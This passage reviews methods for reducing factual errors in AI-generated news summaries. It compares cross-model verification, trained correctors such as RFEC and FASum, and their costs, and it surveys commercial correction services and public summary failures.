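A model that misreads a source while writing a summary may make the same mistake when checking the summary. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* criticizes methods that use one model for both steps on these grounds, and proposes using outside evidence and several different models as judges. Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method, uses one model, which writes questions about its draft and answers them independently before revising. For the Ruzhou draft, the model might generate a question about how many people died and answer it from the source without seeing the draft's figure of 12, which could bias the answer.

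The UltraChat experiment offers some indirect evidence. When Llama 2 criticised and edited its own drafts, 32% got worse and 2% got better. GPT-4 improved 18% of the same drafts and damaged 2%. But GPT-4 is also a much stronger model, so the difference may have little to do with shared blind spots.

In a cleaner test, Wan and colleagues had two models label each sentence as faithful or unfaithful, read each other's reasoning, and answer again until they agreed or reached ten rounds. The table gives balanced accuracy against human labels.

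| Detector | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Adding a second copy of the same model brought no real benefit, while adding a different model raised accuracy by 1.6 and 2.5 points over Claude alone. This would be expected if different models are less likely to miss the same errors than copies of one model are. The gain is small, however, and the mixed pair was still wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

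Detection was also the weak point in the rest of their system. When the researchers told Claude which sentences were wrong, GPT-4o judged that Claude's critiques described the same error as the human annotators in 98.5% of cases. When the two models had to find the wrong sentences themselves, the figure fell to 68.3%, and the models missed nearly all the remaining errors.

The full system uses the mixed pair for detection, two copies of Claude for critiques and two copies of GPT-4o for editing. In the last two steps, the models choose the best of several candidates, because merging candidates into new versions gave no consistent improvement. The full system scored higher than GPT-4o doing all three steps alone, by 3.2 points on MediaSum but only 0.8 on MeetingBank and 1.0 on UltraChat. On MeetingBank, GPT-4o's three-step edit raised the score of the unedited drafts by 4.5 points, so separating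 detection, criticism and editing helped far more there than adding a second model. Both comparisons use MiniCheck scores, since Wan and colleagues did not have people rate the final summaries.

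## Costs of building and running each approach, and their use in products

Most of the cost of changing the summariser comes up front, from preparing data and training a model, while editing the output adds a cost to every summary. Which approach is cheaper depends largely on how many summaries the system will write.

### Training costs

The table gives the one-time costs of several systems. A pass is one run through all the training examples. The V100 and Quadro RTX 8000 are graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks.

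| System | Starts from | Training examples | Passes | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASum | Random values | About 287,000 articles | – | 2 hours per pass on four V100s |
| FC | RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained model | 3.0 million artificial pairs | 5 | – |
| SpanFact, one entity at a time | BERT | About 1.5 million questions | 2 | Four Quadro RTX 8000s |
| T0 editor, 3 billion parameters | T0, a pretrained model | Human corrections | – | 8 hours on one processor |
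| Critic-and-editor loop | An existing language model | None | None | None |

FASum has 108.3 million parameters. Zhu and colleagues had to train all of them from scratch because the layers that process the graph don't fit into existing pretrained models. They also tried three network sizes, which required more training. Before training, the extraction tool had to process all of the collection's articles, about 312,000, which yields roughly 50 million triples at 165.4 per article.

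A corrector does not necessarily take less compute to train. In five passes over its training data, FC processed about 15 million examples, as many as FASum would in 52 passes. Some of those examples also required back-translation. However, one corrector can serve several summarisers, while a team that builds facts or an entailment signal into its summariser has to repeat the training whenever it changes the model.

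The figure for SpanFact's training questions assumes one question per entity in the reference summaries. Dong and colleagues report that these summaries average 4.4 entities for CNN articles and 5.4 for *Daily Mail* articles. A program can create the questions automatically. The T0 editor trained for only 8 hours, but people first had to write the corrections it learned from.

### The cost of each summary

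Data filtering and entailment rewards don't increase the computation needed to write a summary, since the classifier runs only during training. Extracted facts do, because a program has to find them in every new article and the summariser has to read them. If a triple takes up eight tokens, the 165 triples from an average CNN/DailyMail article add about 1,300 tokens to a prompt, which is more than the article itself and enough to exceed the input limit of many older summarisers.

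A corrector that regenerates the text reads the article again and writes a second summary, which roughly doubles the running time if the corrector and the summariser are similar in size. SpanFact writes no new sentences, but its one-at-a-time version runs BERT once for each entity, or about five times for a typical CNN/DailyMail summary.

Reranking N separately sampled drafts takes N generations and N scores. Getting the drafts from a single beam search takes less computation, because one search produces them all, but scoring them still takes time. An entailment classifier that compares every draft sentence with every article sentence makes 900 comparisons to rank ten three-sentence drafts for a 30-sentence article. ConSUM generates 80 summaries of each article and makes 1,024 comparisons between summaries before it checks any draft against the source.

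In a critic-and-editor loop, a draft that the critic accepts immediately needs one extra call to the model. Each round of editing adds two more, so five rounds can take 11 extra calls. If the critic rejected 28 of 100 drafts, as in the earlier estimate for Llama 3.3 70B, and each needed only one round, the loop would average 1.56 extra calls per summary.

Lee, Li and Ouyang measured how long their loop took on DeFacto, the collection of human-corrected XSum summaries. The comparison includes CompEdit, the corrector that deletes unsupported entities. The unedited drafts had a QAFactEval score of 1.922.

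| Editor | V100 processors | Hours | Processor-hours | QAFactEval | Wrong drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompEdit | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.052 | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 14 | 56 | 2.331 | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 32 | 128 | 2.667 | 99% |
| Gemini Pro | Google's servers | 3 | – | 2.352 | 97% |

Llama raised the score most, but it used about 100 times as much processor time as CompEdit. DeFacto contains 2,561 summaries, so Llama took at least 45 seconds per summary on average. A current system would probably need much less time, because the V100 dates from 2017 and most of DeFacto's drafts contain errors, which gave the loop more editing to do than it would have with a good summariser.

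### RFEC: replacing entities without rewriting the summary

RFEC is a corrector designed to run quickly. Its developers, Lee, Park and colleagues, wanted to avoid generating a second summary just to change a name or number. It works in four steps:

1. For each sentence in the draft, find the two article sentences with the most similar wording, and discard the rest of the article.
2. Mark the entities in the draft and in the selected sentences, then run BERT once to get a vector for each entity.
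3. Calculate the probability that each entity in the draft is wrong.
4. For each entity with a probability above 0.5, score every entity in the selected sentences as a replacement. Insert the best one if its score is also above 0.5.

Let sᵢ be the vector of an entity in the draft, vⱼ the vector of a possible replacement, and r the vector of a special marker placed between the draft and the article sentences. The two scores are:

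P(sᵢ is wrong) = σ(sᵢ · W₁r + b₁)

P(vⱼ should replace sᵢ) = σ(sᵢ · W₂vⱼ + b₂)

RFEC learns W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ from reference summaries, half of which the researchers damaged by swapping an entity.

In one example, a draft about the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, dates its first shop to "the last financial year", but the article gives the year as 1864. Suppose the phrase has a 0.95 probability of being wrong, and "1864" scores 0.90 as a replacement while "67,100", the number of staff, scores 0.05. RFEC then replaces the phrase with "1864" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

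The researchers compared RFEC with a BART corrector trained on the same data, running each with and without the sentence selection in step 1. They used one processor to measure speed and accuracy on 3,000 artificial examples, then checked the edits to 62 wrong and 441 correct machine-written summaries by hand.

| Corrector | Summaries per minute | Accuracy, artificial examples | Wrong summaries repaired | Correct summaries spoiled |
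|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, selected sentences | 933 | 90.9% | 8 | 2 |
| BART, full article | 629 | 92.2% | 9 | 7 |
| RFEC, selected sentences | 4,024 | 91.1% | 7 | 2 |
| RFEC, full article | 1,810 | 91.2% | 6 | 3 |

In measured speed, RFEC is 6.4 times as fast as BART with the full article and 4.3 times as fast as BART with selected sentences, although Lee, Park and colleagues describe it as eight times faster. At these speeds, a million summaries would take RFEC about 4 hours and BART 18 to 26 hours. Most of RFEC's time goes on preparation, mainly finding the entities.

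On real errors, the two correctors did about equally well when they read only the selected sentences. Each repaired few of the wrong summaries, far fewer than expected from the artificial test. BART with the full article repaired the most summaries but also spoiled the most. At these rates, it would spoil as many summaries as it repaired if 9.9% of drafts were wrong. For RFEC with selected sentences, the figure is 3.9%, although both figures are based on very small counts.

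RFEC also can't insert a phrase that its entity finder doesn't recognise. One draft placed an event "on Raymond", using a name from the title of a television series, when the article placed it on a front porch. RFEC detected the error but didn't correct it, because "front porch" isn't a named entity and so was never a candidate replacement.

### When does training pay for itself?

Let F be the one-time cost of a method and c the cost it adds to each summary. A method built into the summariser becomes cheaper than an editor after N summaries:

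N = (F_trained − F_editor) / (c_editor − c_trained)

If FASum needs 20 training passes at 8 processor-hours each, training takes 160 processor-hours. An existing BART corrector edits 629 summaries a minute, or 37,740 an hour. If the summariser runs at the same speed, adding the corrector doubles the computing time per summary. Assuming also that the processors in the two studies are equally fast and that the graph adds no running time, the two approaches break even on computing time alone at 160 × 37,740, or about 6.0 million, summaries.

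The result is sensitive to these assumptions. The first five rows of the table vary the calculation that measures cost in computing time, and the last two rows measure cost in money.

| Assumptions | Break-even point, in summaries |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.0 million |
| Extracting and reading facts costs half as much as editing | 12.1 million |
| The editor also needs 100 processor-hours of training | 2.3 million |
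| A free detector sends only 28% of drafts to the editor | 21.6 million |
| RFEC replaces the BART corrector | 38.6 million |
| Training costs $10,000, and editing adds half a cent per summary | 2.0 million |
| Training costs $10,000, and a correction service charges $1.90 per 1,000 summaries | 5.3 million |

The last row uses the launch price of Microsoft's correction service, which AI News reported as 38 cents per 1,000 text records after the first 5,000 free records each month. The calculation assumes that a summary and its source together count as five records, and it ignores the free allowance.

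Computing time is a minor expense for small models. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, FASum's 160 hours would cost $320. If building the system also took $10,000 of staff time, it would have to produce about 195 million summaries to recover the cost through cheaper processing. Large language models cost more per summary, so avoiding a second generation saves more.

A system must also reach the break-even point before its summariser is out of date. Reaching 6.0 million summaries in six months would require about 33,000 a day. A news agency with a few hundred articles a day would do better with an editor, while a phone company that summarises notifications could reach 6.0 million within hours.

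All of these calculations assume that the two methods remove the same number of errors, which no experiment has shown. They also leave out waiting time. An editor can't start until the draft is finished, so the reader waits longer even if the extra computing costs almost nothing.

Training on corrected drafts, as Seethakantha and colleagues did for hospital summaries, can turn a running cost into a one-time cost.

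### Access to the model

Retraining a model requires access to its weights or a fine-tuning service from the company that owns them. An editor needs only the source and the draft, so it also works with closed models. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft unveils new correction tool to address AI hallucination*, Microsoft's tool can correct text from Meta's Llama, which has public weights, and from OpenAI's closed GPT-4o.

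This advantage doesn't apply to every fact-input method. Anyone can add extracted facts to the prompt of a closed model, but a system like FASum can't be used with one because it needs its own graph layers. Reranking also works if the model's owner allows several outputs per request.

An outside editor has a different access problem, because the customer has to send it the source document, which may be unacceptable for hospital notes or unpublished financial reports. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, has a smaller version of its corrector that customers can run on their own machines. Vectara describes this version in *HCMBench*, its announcement of a test kit for correctors, and says the version it hosts is more accurate.

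### Correction as a commercial service

Microsoft announced its correction feature in September 2024 in a blog post, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024). The feature compares a text with documents that the customer supplies and rewrites whatever the documents don't support. Microsoft's product documentation, *Groundedness detection*, still listed correction as a preview in May 2026.

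Microsoft's examples all correct a wrong name, date or number. The service changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane, the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066, and a product's version number from 2.1 to 2.2. Each example pairs a one-sentence text containing one error with a one-sentence source containing the right answer. SpanFact and RFEC were built for the same kind of repair. The examples don't include the difficult cases in the research, such as a phrase with no counterpart in the source.

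Another example shows how a correction can lose context. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the service changes a chatbot's answer from 5% to 4.5%. The corrected answer leaves out the date, so it could mislead a customer who asks a year later. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources up to date and says the service works best in English. It told reporters at the launch that correction does not guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. The documentation gives no error rates.

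Vectara launched its Hallucination Corrector as a preview in May 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Beyond detection*, Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores a language model's response, and the corrector edits it only if the score indicates enough unsupported content. This keeps costs down and leaves most correct drafts unchanged. The customer receives the edited text with an explanation of each change, according to Vectara's *Hallucination correction*. If nothing in the draft has support, the service returns an empty text and recommends deleting the draft (Vectara's *Corrects hallucinations in generated text based on source documents*).

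In its press release, Vectara (2025) says the corrector reduces error rates to below 1% for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes an earlier test of 15 models, in which HHEM scored the summaries before and after editing. The weakest models gained the most, as with FC. But HHEM is Vectara's own detector, so it may overlook the same errors as the corrector.

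Vectara's later test is stronger because it uses a majority vote of HHEM, MiniCheck and a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B, and compares the corrected texts with the unedited ones. Both versions of the corrector improved the scores considerably, but the test still includes no human ratings.

Vectara also published some of its corrector's failures. In one, the source gives only the director, writer and cast of the film *Easy A*, but the draft invents a plot in which a student looks for love on a dating website after a break-up. The corrector removed the break-up but kept the website. Vectara says it trained the model to make small changes, so the model has trouble when most of a draft needs to be deleted. CompEdit and the BART corrector have similar limits.

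Customers can choose whether to replace the draft automatically or show the correction as a suggestion. Someone has to spend time reviewing each suggestion, but they can reject an edit that would add an error to a correct summary.

### Failures in published summaries

In January 2025, Apple suspended its automatic summaries of news notifications after complaints from the BBC. One summary shown to iPhone users falsely said that the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. Checking names would not have caught the error, because the man was a real person in the news and only the action attributed to him was false.

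Newspapers have had similar trouble. *AI in journalism*, a running list of newsroom mistakes (Tobitt, 2026), reports that *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Adding facts to the input or correcting the output would not necessarily have prevented this, because a summary can be faithful to a politician's views and still be false as a quotation.

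Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that *The Daily Beast* tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite the precautions.

These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the number of correct summaries is unknown. A service that sends out 10 million summaries a day would make 10,000 mistakes a day even if 99.9% were right, and a single embarrassing mistake could be enough to end the service. Public cases also over-represent mistakes about famous people, because readers notice those, while a wrong figure in a report on a small company may never be noticed.

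A company's decision to suspend a feature or add a corrector is not evidence about which method works better. Such evidence would require a random sample of real customers' summaries, labeled by people before and after correction. Neither Microsoft nor Vectara includes figures from such a sample in its documentation.
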